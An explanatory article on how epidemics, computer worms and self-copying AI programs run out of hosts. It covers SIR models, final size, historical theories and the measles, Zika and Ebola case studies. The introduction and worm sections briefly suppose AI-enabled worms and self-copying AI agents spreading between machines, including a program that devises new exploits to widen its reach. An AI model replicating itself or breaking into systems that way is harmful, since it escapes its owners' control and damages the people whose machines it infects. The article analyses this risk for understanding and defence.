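# How epidemics, computer worms and self-copying AI run out of hosts

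## How an outbreak uses up its hosts

Infectious diseases, computer worms and self-copying AI programs are all replicators, which spread by making copies of themselves in hosts. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. A host is anything a replicator can occupy, such as a person, a machine or an AI agent (an AI model that acts on a user's behalf, for example by reading messages and running programs).

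Every infection adds a host from which the replicator can spread and removes one to which it could have spread. Early on, the gain matters far more than the loss. Later the loss matters more, and growth slows and then stops even if nobody intervenes. This produces an S-shaped curve of infections, as Halstead and Righetti note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a study for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Mathematicians worked this out for human disease, most famously in the SIR equations of 1927, and computer scientists later applied the same models to worms.

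### A thousand hosts

In a simple model of an outbreak, one of 1,000 hosts starts out infected. The other 999 are susceptible, meaning that the replicator can reach and infect them but has not yet done so. Together they form the susceptible pool. In each round, every infected host contacts two others at random. A susceptible host that is contacted becomes infected and makes two contacts of its own in the next round. Contacting any other host has no effect. After its one round of making contacts, an infected host can no longer infect others or be infected, because it has recovered and is immune, it has died, or, if it is a computer, its owner has cleaned and patched it. Epidemiologists call such a host removed.

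Worked out from the odds and rounded, a typical outbreak runs as follows.

| Round | Susceptible before the round | Newly infected | New infections per infected host | Total infected so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 997 | 4 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 985 | 15 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 6 | 940 | 54 | 1.8 | 114 |
| 8 | 795 | 133 | 1.5 | 338 |
| 9 | 662 | 155 | 1.2 | 493 |
| 10 | 507 | 135 | 0.9 | 628 |
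| 12 | 284 | 46 | 0.5 | 762 |
| 14 | 217 | 9 | 0.4 | 792 |
| End | 202 | 0 | – | 798 |

At the start, nearly every contact is with a susceptible host, so the number of new infections doubles each round. The doubling time is how long the number of infected hosts takes to double early in an outbreak. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when all the others are susceptible. In this example, the doubling time is one round and R0 is 2.

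By round 8, about a fifth of the contacts fall on hosts that the replicator has already used. By round 10, about half do, and some of the rest reach the same susceptible host as another contact, so 155 infected hosts produce only 135 new ones. Each of those 155 is as active as the first host was, but fewer susceptible hosts remain. This loss of susceptible hosts through infection is called depletion. The fourth column of the table shows its effect on the effective reproduction number, R, which is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects at a given moment, when some hosts are no longer susceptible. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

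About 300 of the 798 infections come after the peak in round 9, while the outbreak is shrinking. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) explain in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* that many hosts are still infected when R falls below 1, and they go on infecting others, though fewer than before. Epidemiologists call these late infections the overshoot, and *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* warns against dismissing them just because the outbreak is already declining.

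When the outbreak ends, the replicator has not reached about 200 of the 1,000 hosts. These hosts had no special protection and escaped by chance. The 798 infected hosts made about 1,600 contacts, an average of 1.6 for each host in the pool, and that many contacts made at random will miss about one host in five. The final size of an outbreak is the share of the original pool infected by the end, which here is about 80 per cent.

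The example simplifies real outbreaks in two ways. First, every infected host makes exactly two contacts, so the outbreak is almost certain to get going. Real hosts vary, and a real outbreak can die out by chance while it is still tiny. Britton and Lindenstrand (2008), in *Epidemic modelling*, calculate that when R0 is 1.5 and all infections last equally long, a single first case sets off a large outbreak only about 58 per cent of the time. Second, every host in the example is equally likely to meet every other. Real people have a limited circle of acquaintances, a central point in Kuperman's (2013) review, *Epidemics on social networks*, so a replicator can use up the hosts around it while plenty remain elsewhere.

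### When infected hosts do not drop out

The example is an SIR model, in which hosts go from susceptible to infected to removed. It fits many worms badly, because an infected computer may keep sending out copies until somebody notices. In an SI model, infected hosts stay infected. With the same 1,000 hosts and two contacts from every infected host in every round, the total infected goes 3, 9, 27, 77, 210, 481, 802, 960, 994, 999 over successive rounds. Growth slows for the same reason as before, but this time every host is eventually infected. Saturation is the state in which the replicator has infected nearly every host it could infect.

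If a host stayed infectious forever in an unlimited population, it would infect an unlimited number of others, so R0 would be infinite. *Real-time growth rate for general stochastic SIR epidemics on unclustered networks* (2015) points out that R0 is finite on a network, where a host can infect no more others than it has neighbours.

In the SIS model, infected hosts recover and become susceptible again, so the pool of susceptible hosts refills as the replicator empties it. Kuperman gives malaria and meningitis as examples; a computer that its owner wipes and reconnects without fixing the security hole would be another. If R0 is above 1, the number of infected hosts climbs and then levels off, with part of the population infected at any time, while the cumulative number of infections keeps rising.

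In the SIR example, the outbreak is over when no infected hosts remain, so the end of spread is also the end of infection. In the SI version, spread ends because every machine is infected, and the replicator still occupies all 1,000 of them. It may do the most harm after that point. Some worms are designed to build a botnet, a network of captured computers that the attacker later uses to send spam or to flood a website with traffic. Halstead and Righetti also describe how an attacker could hold back the payload, the part of a malicious program that does the intended harm, until the worm has infected a large number of systems. In that case, an end to new infections would not mean that the danger had passed.

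### Three ways to stop

An outbreak can stop by depleting its hosts, even if no one defends against it. Depletion is recognisable because the replicator has reached a large share of the hosts it could have reached, and most of its remaining contacts are with hosts it has already used.

People or software can also put hosts out of reach before the replicator gets to them, through vaccination, staying at home, disconnecting a computer or installing a patch (an update that repairs the flaw a worm uses to get in). This can make an outbreak much smaller even if R0 stays the same. *The complex interplay between risk tolerance and the spread of infectious diseases* models a population in which cautious people adopt protection such as masks or distancing. With an R0 of 2 and protection at its strongest, the outbreak ends after infecting half the population. Depletion alone would have brought R down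 to 1 at that point, so the protection removes the whole overshoot, which would spare about 300 hosts in the 1,000-host example.

A replicator may also stop itself. Computer programs can have an off switch, unlike viruses in people. The worm Code Red stopped spreading after a date set in its code, and WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files in 2017, contained a check that an outsider used as a kill switch.

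To learn from a past outbreak, we need to know whether it ran out of hosts, was stopped by defenders or reached a built-in stopping point. Suppose a worm infects 300 machines and stops. If only about 300 had the flaw it used, it stopped because it ran out of hosts. If 10,000 had the flaw and their owners disconnected them, the defenders stopped it, and a faster worm might have spread further. If the worm stopped on a date set in its code, we can't use the total of 300 to infer how many machines were vulnerable or how well the defenders responded. Several of these causes can operate at once, since a worm slows down as it runs out of hosts, which gives people more time to patch. Halstead and Righetti think a large worm's spread would slow substantially once it had infected a third to a half of the vulnerable systems.

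### Two meanings of "fast"

A "fast-spreading" replicator may be one with a short doubling time or one with a high R0. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call an epidemic's growth rate its speed and its reproduction number its strength. R0 is the number of hosts that one host infects, whether that takes a second or a year.

*The growth rate of a disease* (Gog, Thomas and Freiberger, 2023) illustrates this with HIV and measles, drawing a curve for each with a reproduction number of 2. HIV takes months to pass from one person to the next, while measles takes days. At the growth rates given there, HIV cases double in about a year and measles cases in about twelve days.

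Changing how long a round lasts does not change the outbreak's final size. With 1,000 hosts, the outbreak takes months if a round lasts a week and less than half a minute if a round lasts a second, but the table stays the same and about 800 hosts are infected either way. Britton and Lindenstrand state the general result that, in a model of this kind, the way infectiousness is spread over time affects the course of the epidemic but not its final size.

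The number of hosts in the pool limits the size of an outbreak, and R0 determines how close an uninterrupted outbreak comes to that limit. If each infected host contacts three others instead of two, the final size rises from 80 per cent to 94 per cent. With four contacts it is 98 per cent. These gains are small because few hosts are left to infect. The final size is much more sensitive to R0 when R0 is close to 1. At an R0 of 1.1 it is only about 18 per cent, and Diekmann and colleagues draw attention to how steeply the curve climbs from there. This relation holds in simple models, but *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* cautions that R0 soon stops determining the final size by itself as a model becomes more complex.

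The two meanings are easy to confuse, partly because they are connected. If rounds stay the same length, a higher R0 also shortens the doubling time. With three contacts per host, for example, infections triple each round. Observers of a new outbreak can read the doubling time off the case counts, but to work out R0 they also need to know how long one infection takes to cause the next. Disease modellers have often focused on R0 anyway. Dushoff and Park looked at seven early analyses of COVID-19, posted between 23 and 26 January 2020, and found that only one reported a doubling time.

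### The claim and what it assumes

If a thousandfold change in pace does not change the number of infections, this suggests that the size of the susceptible pool, not the speed of spread, limits the damage. Halstead and Righetti reason partly in this way when they take the number of computers open to a worm as the upper bound on its infections. The claim depends on three assumptions: the pool stays fixed during the outbreak except for the hosts that the infection uses up, the replicator cannot enlarge the pool, and harm is proportional to the number of hosts infected.

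The pool of hosts can grow or shrink during an outbreak. It grows when children are born, when immunity fades or when people connect new machines, and a slow replicator may survive for years by infecting these newly available hosts. The pool shrinks when people protect themselves, and the number of hosts infected then also depends on the doubling time. Suppose that defenders of the 1,000 hosts need ten hours from the first infection to prepare a patch, and then install it everywhere at once. With the same starting pool and R0, the replicator will have infected 628 hosts by then if a round lasts one hour, but only 60 if a round lasts two hours.

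Whether a replicator can enlarge its pool of possible hosts depends on how it gets in. An ordinary worm carries one or a few exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of particular flaws, and it can't infect a computer without those flaws, however often it contacts it. Viruses are less limited, since a mutation can let them infect people who were immune. Halstead and Righetti restrict their study to worms that cannot "agentically change their code after release". A program that could study an unfamiliar machine and devise a new way in would have no fixed pool of hosts, and the size of the pool would depend partly on the program's skill.

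Halstead and Righetti's simplest estimates multiply the number of infections by a cost per infection, though they themselves doubt that harm is proportional to infections. A company may have to shut down once a tenth of its computers are infected, in which case infecting the rest adds much less to the loss. Cleaning 100 million machines also need not cost a hundred times as much as cleaning one million, because the same methods work for both. These two effects make harm grow more slowly than the number of infections. Other effects increase harm by reaching beyond the infected machines. A firm with no infected computers still loses money when its supplier's computers are down, and some worms send so much traffic that they can shut down a network for every machine on it, including those they could never have infected.

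## 1840 to 1927: why epidemics end before everyone is infected

Nineteenth-century statisticians could chart the rise and fall of an epidemic in detail, but doctors disagreed about why it fell. Some thought the disease weakened as it passed from person to person, while others thought it ran short of people to infect. Either process would make cases rise and then fall, so counting cases could not show which explanation was right. A replicator that weakens by itself may stop long before hosts become scarce, in which case the number of hosts does not limit the outbreak.

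### Farr's curve and Brownlee's explanation

William Farr, a British statistician, studied the smallpox epidemic that killed more than 30,000 people in England and Wales between 1837 and 1839. Martin, in *The Epidemic Curve of Smallpox*, quotes Farr asking why weekly deaths in London climbed from 5 to 88 and then fell "through the same measured steps". In 1840, Farr published his answer, that the ratio between one period's deaths and the next changes in a regular way. During the decline, London's quarterly deaths were 1,103, 959, 611, 240 and 91. Farr calculated a series of 1,103, 967, 611, 278 and 91. Each calculated figure is a smaller percentage of the one before it (88, 63, 45 and then 33 per cent), and each percentage is about 0.72 times the previous one. A series with this pattern follows a bell-shaped curve.

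The match is less impressive than it looks because, by Martin's reconstruction, Farr probably calculated his series from the first, third and fifth real figures, which leaves only two to test it. But Farr also used a modified version of his law to forecast an epidemic of cattle plague, when a member of the House of Commons expected it to kill nearly all the cattle. Critics attacked the forecast, but its main points proved correct. In 1873 another writer tried the method on cholera and scarlet fever without success.

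Farr's law describes a curve but doesn't explain it. Farr thought that whatever causes the disease loses potency with every person it passes through, an idea that Heesterbeek (2005), in *The Law of Mass-Action in Epidemiology*, traces to the chemist Justus von Liebig. The British epidemiologist John Brownlee later put this idea in mathematical form, proposing that infectivity falls by a constant ratio, as the amount of a substance does in a simple chemical reaction. *Studies in the meaning and relationships of birth and death rates*, a paper from the same line of research, lists both this loss of infectivity and the fading protection of vaccination as processes that follow such a ratio.

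Brownlee's assumption produces a bell curve. Suppose that each case infects two others at first and that this number falls by a tenth every round. Cases multiply by 2, then by 1.8, then by 1.62, until the multiplier drops below 1 in the eighth round and the epidemic starts to shrink. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of hosts, so the epidemic would be as large in a city as in a whole country. Brownlee saw no evidence that epidemics declined for lack of susceptible people.

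### Running short of people

The physician John Snow had argued the opposite in 1853, that an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. Piotr En'ko, a doctor at a boarding institution in St Petersburg, was probably the first to turn this idea into a working model. Dietz (2009), in *Epidemics*, reproduces En'ko's 1889 calculations for a measles outbreak among 133 susceptible people. The model predicted 79 cases in the first generation after the initial case and 53 in the second. The actual numbers were 70 and 45, followed by two more cases, so 16 people escaped infection, whereas the model predicted that almost nobody would. En'ko published in Russian, and almost nobody read his work for a century.

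William Hamer, a London public health doctor, calculated in 1906 how small a shortage of susceptible people could make a measles epidemic decline. At the peak of a wave, cases are neither rising nor falling, so each case infects an average of one other person. Hamer estimated that over the next 14 weeks, measles infected about 30,000 more people in London than joined the susceptible pool. By then cases were falling from about 2,500 to 2,000 in a fortnight, so each case was infecting an average of only 0.8 others. If the shortage was the sole cause, the pool had shrunk by a fifth. Those 30,000 people were therefore a fifth of the pool, which had held 150,000 at the peak. Measles was declining even though 120,000 susceptible people remained in the city. Hamer thought it absurd to suppose that an epidemic ends only when it has attacked everyone it can. His calculation assumes that depletion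 causes the decline, so it doesn't test that idea, but it shows that Brownlee's weakening germ wasn't needed to explain it.

Ronald Ross, who had studied malaria in the tropics, generalized the idea in what he called a theory of happenings. Some happenings, such as accidents, come from outside at a steady rate. Others pass from person to person, and Ross included political parties and religious sects among these, along with infections. For these he considered a simple rule in which the number of new cases is proportional to the number of people affected multiplied by the number not yet affected.

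Anderson McKendrick, a Scottish army doctor who had served under Ross in Sierra Leone, reached the same rule from chemistry. By the law of mass action, two substances react at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations, because molecules must collide to react. In 1912 McKendrick treated an infection as a collision between an infected and an uninfected animal. Heesterbeek credits him with bringing the law into epidemiology but notes little evidence that real contacts follow it closely. The law assumes that hosts mix evenly, as in the example of 1,000 hosts.

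### The equations of 1927

Kermack and McKendrick (1927) showed in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* that an epidemic can end without either of the two causes usually given, that no susceptible people remain or that the germ has lost its virulence. They assumed that everyone is equally susceptible at the start and that one infection brings complete immunity. Their general theory allows infectivity and the chance of recovery to change from day to day during an illness. The SIR equations, which McKendrick had already published in 1914, are the special case in which both stay constant.

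Let s, i and r be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and removed. They always add up to 1. The equations give the rate at which each share changes over time:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The letter β (beta) is the number of contacts per day in which an infected host could pass on the infection. Only a share s of those contacts reach susceptible hosts, so an infected host causes βs new infections a day, and all infected hosts together cause βsi. The first equation subtracts this amount from the susceptible share, and the second adds it to the infected share. The letter γ (gamma) is the rate at which infected hosts recover or die, so γi moves from the infected share to the removed share.

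An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, or five days if γ is 0.2 per day. A host that makes β contacts a day for 1/γ days makes β/γ contacts in all, so R0 = β/γ. If β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, R0 is 2.

The second equation also shows when the outbreak peaks. Since β equals R0 times γ, it can take this form:

di/dt = γi(R0s − 1)

The product R0s is the effective reproduction number, R. It is the number of contacts that one host makes while infectious, multiplied by the chance that each contact reaches a susceptible host. While R is above 1, the bracket is positive and the number of infected hosts grows. Growth stops when R0s = 1, or s = 1/R0, even though the germ is as infectious as it was at the start. At that point, half the population is still susceptible if R0 is 2, and a quarter if R0 is 4. Kermack and McKendrick explain that below this level an infected person is more likely to recover or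 die than to infect someone else.

### How many escape

The equations have no simple solution that gives the number of cases on a particular date. The final size is much easier to find, because time drops out. Dividing the first equation by the third gives:

ds/dr = −R0s

For each small increase in the removed share, the susceptible share falls in proportion to its own size. A quantity that shrinks in this way follows an exponential curve. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the result is:

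s = exp(−R0r)

At the end of the outbreak nobody is infected, so everyone is either removed or still susceptible. Call the final size z. Then r = z and s = 1 − z, and putting these into the last equation gives:

z = 1 − exp(−R0z)

The unknown z appears on both sides of the equation, but trial and error finds it quickly. For an R0 of 2, putting a guess of 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.798, and putting that back in gives 0.797.

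Barbour and Reinert (2013), in *Approximating the epidemic curve*, explain the same equation from the position of one host. Over the whole outbreak, infected hosts make an average of R0z contacts with each member of the population. If these contacts happen at random, a host's chance of receiving none is exp(−R0z). Hosts that receive none escape infection, so their share of the population, 1 − z, equals exp(−R0z).

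The table gives the results to the nearest per cent. The share infected by the peak is 1 − 1/R0.

| R0 | Infected by the peak | Infected after the peak (overshoot) | Final size | Never infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 15% | 31% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 27% | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 75% | 23% | 98% | 2% |

The final size never reaches 100 per cent, however high R0 is, because the chance of receiving no contact never quite falls to zero.

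With an R0 of 2, only 15 per cent of the population is infectious at the peak, because about 35 per cent has already recovered or died. Those 15 per cent start chains that infect another 30 per cent of the population, which is about the largest overshoot the model produces. Overshoot is smaller when R0 is lower, because fewer hosts are infectious at the peak, and also when R0 is much higher, because fewer susceptible hosts are left.

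Kermack and McKendrick found a rule of thumb for small epidemics. If a population is larger than the threshold size, at which R would be exactly 1, the outbreak infects about twice the excess. With an R0 of 1.2, the excess is 17 per cent of the population, so the rule gives 33 per cent infected, close to the true 31. The rule becomes inaccurate for larger outbreaks, and at an R0 of 2 it would mean that everyone is infected.

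Kermack and McKendrick wrote of a threshold because, in their model, people who live closer together meet more often, so R0 rises with population density. Suppose the threshold for some disease is 1,000 people in a given area. If 1,200 live there, R0 is 1.2 and about 820 escape infection. If 4,000 live there, R0 is 4 and only about 80 escape. More than three times as many hosts produce about ten times as many infections. Kermack and McKendrick warned that the longer an epidemic is delayed while a population grows, the greater the catastrophe when it comes. None of this applies if each host makes the same number of contacts whatever the size of the population, as in the earlier example of 1,000 hosts. The number infected then grows in proportion to the population.

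### What a faster epidemic changes

The equations show why the length of a round made no difference to the final size among the 1,000 hosts. If β and γ both become ten times larger, so does every term on the right-hand side of the three equations, and the shares s, i and r pass through the same values ten times faster. R0, the ratio of β to γ, stays the same, and it is the only parameter in the final size equation.

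Other ways to speed up an epidemic do change the ratio. The doubling time in the table comes from the outbreak's initial growth rate, β − γ.

| Contacts per day (β) | Removal rate per day (γ) | R0 | Doubling time | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 3.5 days | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 hours | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.7 days | 94% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 days | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.5 days | 94% |
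| 0.4 | 0 | no limit | 1.7 days | 100% |

The first two rows differ only in timing. In the third and fourth, hosts make more contacts but recover no faster, so the epidemic grows more quickly and infects more hosts, though each further rise in R0 adds less to its size. A rise in R0 has more effect near the threshold. When R0 is exactly 1 there is no epidemic, but a 5 per cent rise in infectivity produces one that infects about 9 per cent of the population.

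The epidemic in the fifth row has the same doubling time as the one in the first, but it infects 94 per cent of hosts instead of 80 because each host stays infectious for ten days instead of five.

The last row is the SI model, in which nobody recovers. McKendrick wrote it down in 1912, using the example of an itch spreading among guinea pigs, and computer scientists later fitted it to worms. Changing β affects only when saturation occurs.

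The argument that speed does not change the final size therefore holds only if removal speeds up in proportion to infection. In many diseases the two go together, since an infection that runs its course quickly must also spread quickly to survive. But when people do the removing, infection can speed up without removal. If a replicator starts to spread ten times as fast while doctors or system administrators take as long as before to find and isolate each case, only β rises, and R0 becomes ten times higher. This would greatly enlarge an outbreak that the defenders were just managing to contain, but add little to one that was already going to reach 98 per cent of its hosts.

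### When chance ends an outbreak early

The SIR equations treat the number of hosts as continuous, so in them an R0 above 1 always produces an epidemic, whereas some real outbreaks die out by chance. Barbour and Reinert show that, if all cases are equally infectious and pass on the infection at random, the solution of the final size equation is also the chance that one case starts a large outbreak. With an R0 of 2, a single case has about an 80 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak, which then infects about 80 per cent of the population.

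The chance of a large outbreak is lower when infectious periods vary. A constant recovery rate makes many infections very short, and those cases often infect no one. The probability that a single introduction dies out early is then 1/R0, or one half when R0 is 2. *Mathematical analysis of a mouse experiment suggests little role for resource depletion* (Ahmed, Moore and colleagues, 2017) applies this standard result to viruses inside the body. Early extinction is much less likely after several separate introductions, because every one of them has to die out. With three introductions and an R0 of 2, the chance of a large outbreak rises from 50 to about 88 per cent.

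Outbreaks that die out early pull the average down. Wilkinson, Ball and Sharkey (2016), in *The Deterministic Kermack-McKendrick Model Bounds the General Stochastic Epidemic*, proved that, as mathematicians had long suspected, the SIR equations overstate the average number of hosts removed in random outbreaks with the same rates, at every moment after the start. With one initial case and an R0 of 2 in a large population, the equations give a final size of 80 per cent, while the average over many random outbreaks is about 40 per cent because half of them end after very few infections. An individual outbreak can still exceed 80 per cent by chance. An outbreak that takes off in a large population follows the SIR curve closely, after a delay that depends on its first few infections.

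### Plague in Bombay

Kermack and McKendrick compared their theory with one real epidemic, the plague on the island of Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906. Their approximate solution of the SIR equations gives a symmetrical curve that peaks at 890 deaths a week in the seventeenth week, adds up to about 8,900 deaths, and follows the recorded deaths fairly well. Fleas carry plague from rats to people, so Kermack and McKendrick had to assume that human deaths mirrored an epidemic among rats, and that the rats mixed evenly and were all equally susceptible. They admitted that none of their assumptions was strictly true and advised readers not to draw conclusions from the numerical values.

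If the curve is read as a direct description of people, it doesn't determine how many were susceptible. Deaths at first double about every 12 days. That growth fits an R0 of 1.1 if an infection lasts a little under two days, or an R0 of 1.4 if it lasts a week. If nearly every infection was fatal, 8,900 deaths would mean about 50,000 susceptible people with an R0 of 1.1 and about 17,000 with an R0 of 1.4. The two curves look much alike, and nobody had counted the susceptible people.

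Bacaër (2012), in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, calls this graph the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology, but argues that it does not illustrate what it is meant to. A model with constant rates fits the deaths only if those rates take quite unrealistic values. Plague also returned to Bombay in a regular seasonal pattern every year from 1897 until at least 1911. An early investigation, *On the Seasonal Prevalence of Plague in India*, describes epidemics of about three months that tended to recur at the same time of year in each place. Bacaër concludes that the season drove the epidemic of 1906 and that a shortage of susceptible people did not end it. A yearly cycle does not rule out some depletion of susceptible rats, but the fall in deaths is no evidence for it, because deaths would have fallen anyway when the season changed.

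In 1952 Helen Abbey tested a model in which each round of infection depletes the pool of susceptible people, using data from about 20 epidemics in English boarding and naval schools. As Dietz recounts, the model failed badly when she used the reported number of susceptible pupils. It did much better when she fitted that number to the data, but in most of the epidemics the fitted number equalled the number of pupils who had fallen ill. An epidemic will always seem to have used up its hosts if the size of the pool is derived from the number of cases.

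Overestimating the number of susceptible people makes the estimate of R0 too low. In 1967 smallpox infected 30 of the 120 people in a religious community in Abakaliki, Nigeria. If all 120 were susceptible, the final size equation gives an R0 of only 1.15. A later analysis that accounted for who had been vaccinated and how infectiousness changed during the illness gave an estimate of 6.87.

A better test is to change the number of hosts infected at the start. If depletion alone stops an outbreak with an R0 of 2, a single case leads to about 80 per cent of hosts being infected, and starting with more cases can raise that total by at most a quarter. Ahmed and colleagues applied this reasoning to influenza in mice, with lung cells as the hosts. Mice that received a thousand times as much virus had about 21 times as much infection over the following days. Depletion could explain that difference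 only if R0 were below 1.04, but an earlier study had estimated it at 22. A model in which infected cells release interferon, a signal that makes other cells resistant, fitted the data well. In that model, at a low dose closer to natural infection, interferon reduced the amount of infection by 92 per cent and depletion by 5 per cent. The test assumes that the virus can reach all the cells. If it rarely crossed between separate patches of lung, a larger dose could start infections in more patches, and depletion within each patch could produce the same result.

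## 1846 to 2022: real epidemics that ran out of hosts, and others that did not

In Abbey's school epidemics, the number of cases also served as the count of people who could have caught the disease, so every outbreak seemed to have used up its hosts. A fair test needs a separate count of those people. Such counts are rare, and one of the best comes from a group of small islands.

### Measles on the Faroe Islands

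At the end of March 1846, a cabinetmaker who had visited people with measles in Copenhagen sailed from there to the Faroe Islands in the North Atlantic. He fell ill in early April. The islands had been free of measles since 1781, so hardly anyone under 65 was immune. Panum, a young Danish doctor who spent almost five months there, estimated in *Observations Made During the Epidemic of Measles on the Faroe Islands* that about 6,000 of the 7,782 inhabitants caught measles within half a year.

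That is 77 per cent, which would fit an R0 of 1.9 if the whole population had been in the pool of possible hosts. But Panum lists 15 places, with 1,132 inhabitants in total, that kept measles out by cutting off contact with infected villages. Elsewhere, single households shut themselves in, and he estimated that quarantine protected about 1,500 people in all. None of the 98 old people he met who had had measles in 1781 caught it again. Excluding these two groups, the pool was at most about 6,200 people, and measles infected roughly 97 per cent of them.

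Outbreaks in single villages fit the higher figure. Ten men from Tjörnevig caught measles at a whale hunt on 4 June and came out in a rash on the 18th. About two weeks later, so did nearly everyone else in the village. When Panum arrived on 2 July, 80 of the 100 inhabitants were ill. The ten men had each infected at least seven others on average in a single round, and could not have infected many more because so few people were left.

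Measles reached the villages at different times between April and September. In a typical village it ended after two or three rounds of infection, while it was still spreading elsewhere. A shortage of hosts in each village would produce this pattern, but a change of season or a general weakening of the germ would not. Panum thought the infection lost intensity towards the end, because people in the last villages fell ill more gradually. But ten households in each of two of those villages had escaped by isolating themselves, so caution may explain the slower spread. The outbreak ended in the villages that measles entered because it ran out of hosts, and quarantine protected the other villages.

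### Zika in Latin America

Zika is a virus that mosquitoes carry from person to person. Brazil confirmed its first case in May 2015, and in February 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency because infection during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. *Zika epidemic likely to end within three years*, by Wighton, reports a forecast made later that year by Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London. They expected the epidemic to end in two to three years, because people are unlikely to catch Zika twice. They did not expect another large epidemic for at least ten years, until a new generation had grown up without exposure. Ferguson added that slowing the spread might prolong the epidemic, since the population would take longer to become immune.

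Cases fell steeply in 2017. Alves, Leal and Alves (2020), in *Zika virus seroprevalence in women who gave birth during Zika virus outbreak*, date the end of Brazil's outbreak to May 2017 and note that the country had taken no effective measures to control it. The forecast timing was correct, but a year with fewer mosquitoes could have produced the same decline. To find out whether Zika had run out of hosts, researchers had to test people's blood for antibodies, because most infections cause no symptoms and never appear in the case counts.

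The clearest evidence comes from Salvador, a large city in north-eastern Brazil. In *High Zika Virus Seroprevalence in Salvador, Northeastern Brazil Limits the Potential* (2017), Netto, Moreira-Soto and colleagues tested 633 people and found Zika antibodies in 63 per cent. Past infection with dengue, a related virus, can cause false positives, so they also tested stored blood from patients with HIV. Only 7 per cent of samples from 2013 and 2 per cent from 2014 were positive, compared with 17 per cent from 2015 and 53 per cent from 2016. Since dengue was already common in 2013, false positives can explain only a small part of the later figures.

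Netto and colleagues estimated an R0 of 2.1. In the SIR model, an epidemic with that R0 peaks when 52 per cent of the pool has been infected and ends at 82 per cent. The measured 63 per cent lies between the two, as expected if the epidemic had stopped growing for lack of hosts. This check is weaker than it seems, because the R0 estimate relied partly on the blood survey. The figure may have fallen short of 82 per cent because exposure was unequal. Among tuberculosis patients, who were mostly poor, 86 per cent had antibodies, compared with 49 per cent of university employees.

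Elsewhere the evidence that Zika ran out of hosts is weaker. *Leveraging multiple data types to estimate the size of the Zika epidemic* (Moore, Oidtman and colleagues, 2020) fits a statistical model to case reports and estimates 132 million infections in Latin America and the Caribbean, about a fifth of the population. National estimates range from 8 per cent in Peru to 36 per cent in Ecuador. These averages combine places where Zika spread freely with places where the mosquitoes that carry it are scarce. Within Brazil, the estimates run from 2 per cent in the state of Paraná to 77 per cent in Sergipe. The number of people Zika could infect was therefore smaller than the population, but nobody knows by how much.

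Blood surveys for Zika can disagree even about one city. In Recife, an early study found recent infection in 64 per cent of a group of new mothers, but a later survey of the general population, *Seroprevalence of Dengue, Chikungunya and Zika*, found antibodies in only 35 per cent. *Zika Virus Seroprevalence in Urban and Rural Areas of Suriname, 2017* (Langerak, Brinkman and colleagues, 2019) also found 35 per cent overall, and 25 per cent in a remote rainforest village. *Assessing vulnerability for future Zika virus outbreaks using seroprevalence data* (Roell, Pezzi and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 24 per cent across 38 places in the Americas, with only six above 50 per cent. Roell and colleagues ask why the epidemic stopped "with large populations unaffected".

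Roell and colleagues compare these figures with a threshold of about 65 per cent, taken from Salvador and the Pacific island of Yap. That threshold is probably too high, because the totals infected there include the overshoot. Moore and colleagues also overlook the overshoot. They give final sizes of 29 to 83 per cent for R0 values of 1.4 to 6, but those are the shares infected by the peak. The final sizes would be 51 to nearly 100 per cent. Of the 38 places, 22 are in thinly populated French Guiana, and antibodies may have faded before some of the surveys. A lower threshold and better surveys would narrow the gap between the figures and the threshold but probably not close it.

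In *Projecting the end of the Zika virus epidemic in Latin America*, O'Reilly, Lowe and colleagues (2018) modelled 90 large cities and islands and concluded more firmly that Zika had spread until it depleted its hosts, despite campaigns against mosquitoes. But they assumed that those campaigns had no effect and that the weather followed the same seasonal pattern every year, so only depletion could end the epidemic for good in their model. They also point out that reported dengue and chikungunya cases fell in Brazil too. Netto and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of their sample in Salvador had caught chikungunya, so a shortage of hosts can't explain a fall in cases there. Whatever did cause it may also have reduced Zika, which the same mosquitoes carry. Depletion is a good explanation for Salvador and a few other hard-hit cities, but it is unproven for much of the continent.

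### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014 did not run out of hosts. Ebola spreads through contact with the bodily fluids of the sick and the dead. The three countries had about 22 million inhabitants, almost all of them susceptible. Early estimates put R0 at around 1.8. An unchecked SIR epidemic with that R0 would infect 73 per cent of the population, or about 16 million people.

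In September 2014 Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They assumed 2.5 real cases for every reported one, which gave about 21,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of that month. Without further intervention or changes in behaviour, they projected 1.4 million by 20 January 2015, about six doublings in 16 weeks. The affected countries reported about 28,600 cases over the whole epidemic. The same allowance for missed cases would mean about 72,000 infections, or 0.3 per cent of the pool of potential hosts.

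The West African Ebola epidemic stopped because people kept the virus from passing from one host to the next. Treatment units isolated patients, health workers traced their contacts, and trained teams buried the dead, whom families had traditionally washed and touched. Kucharski and colleagues (2015) estimated that extra treatment beds alone prevented about 57,000 cases in Sierra Leone by early February 2015. In Liberia, cases began to fall before many of the new treatment units had opened, so communities' own precautions probably mattered a great deal.

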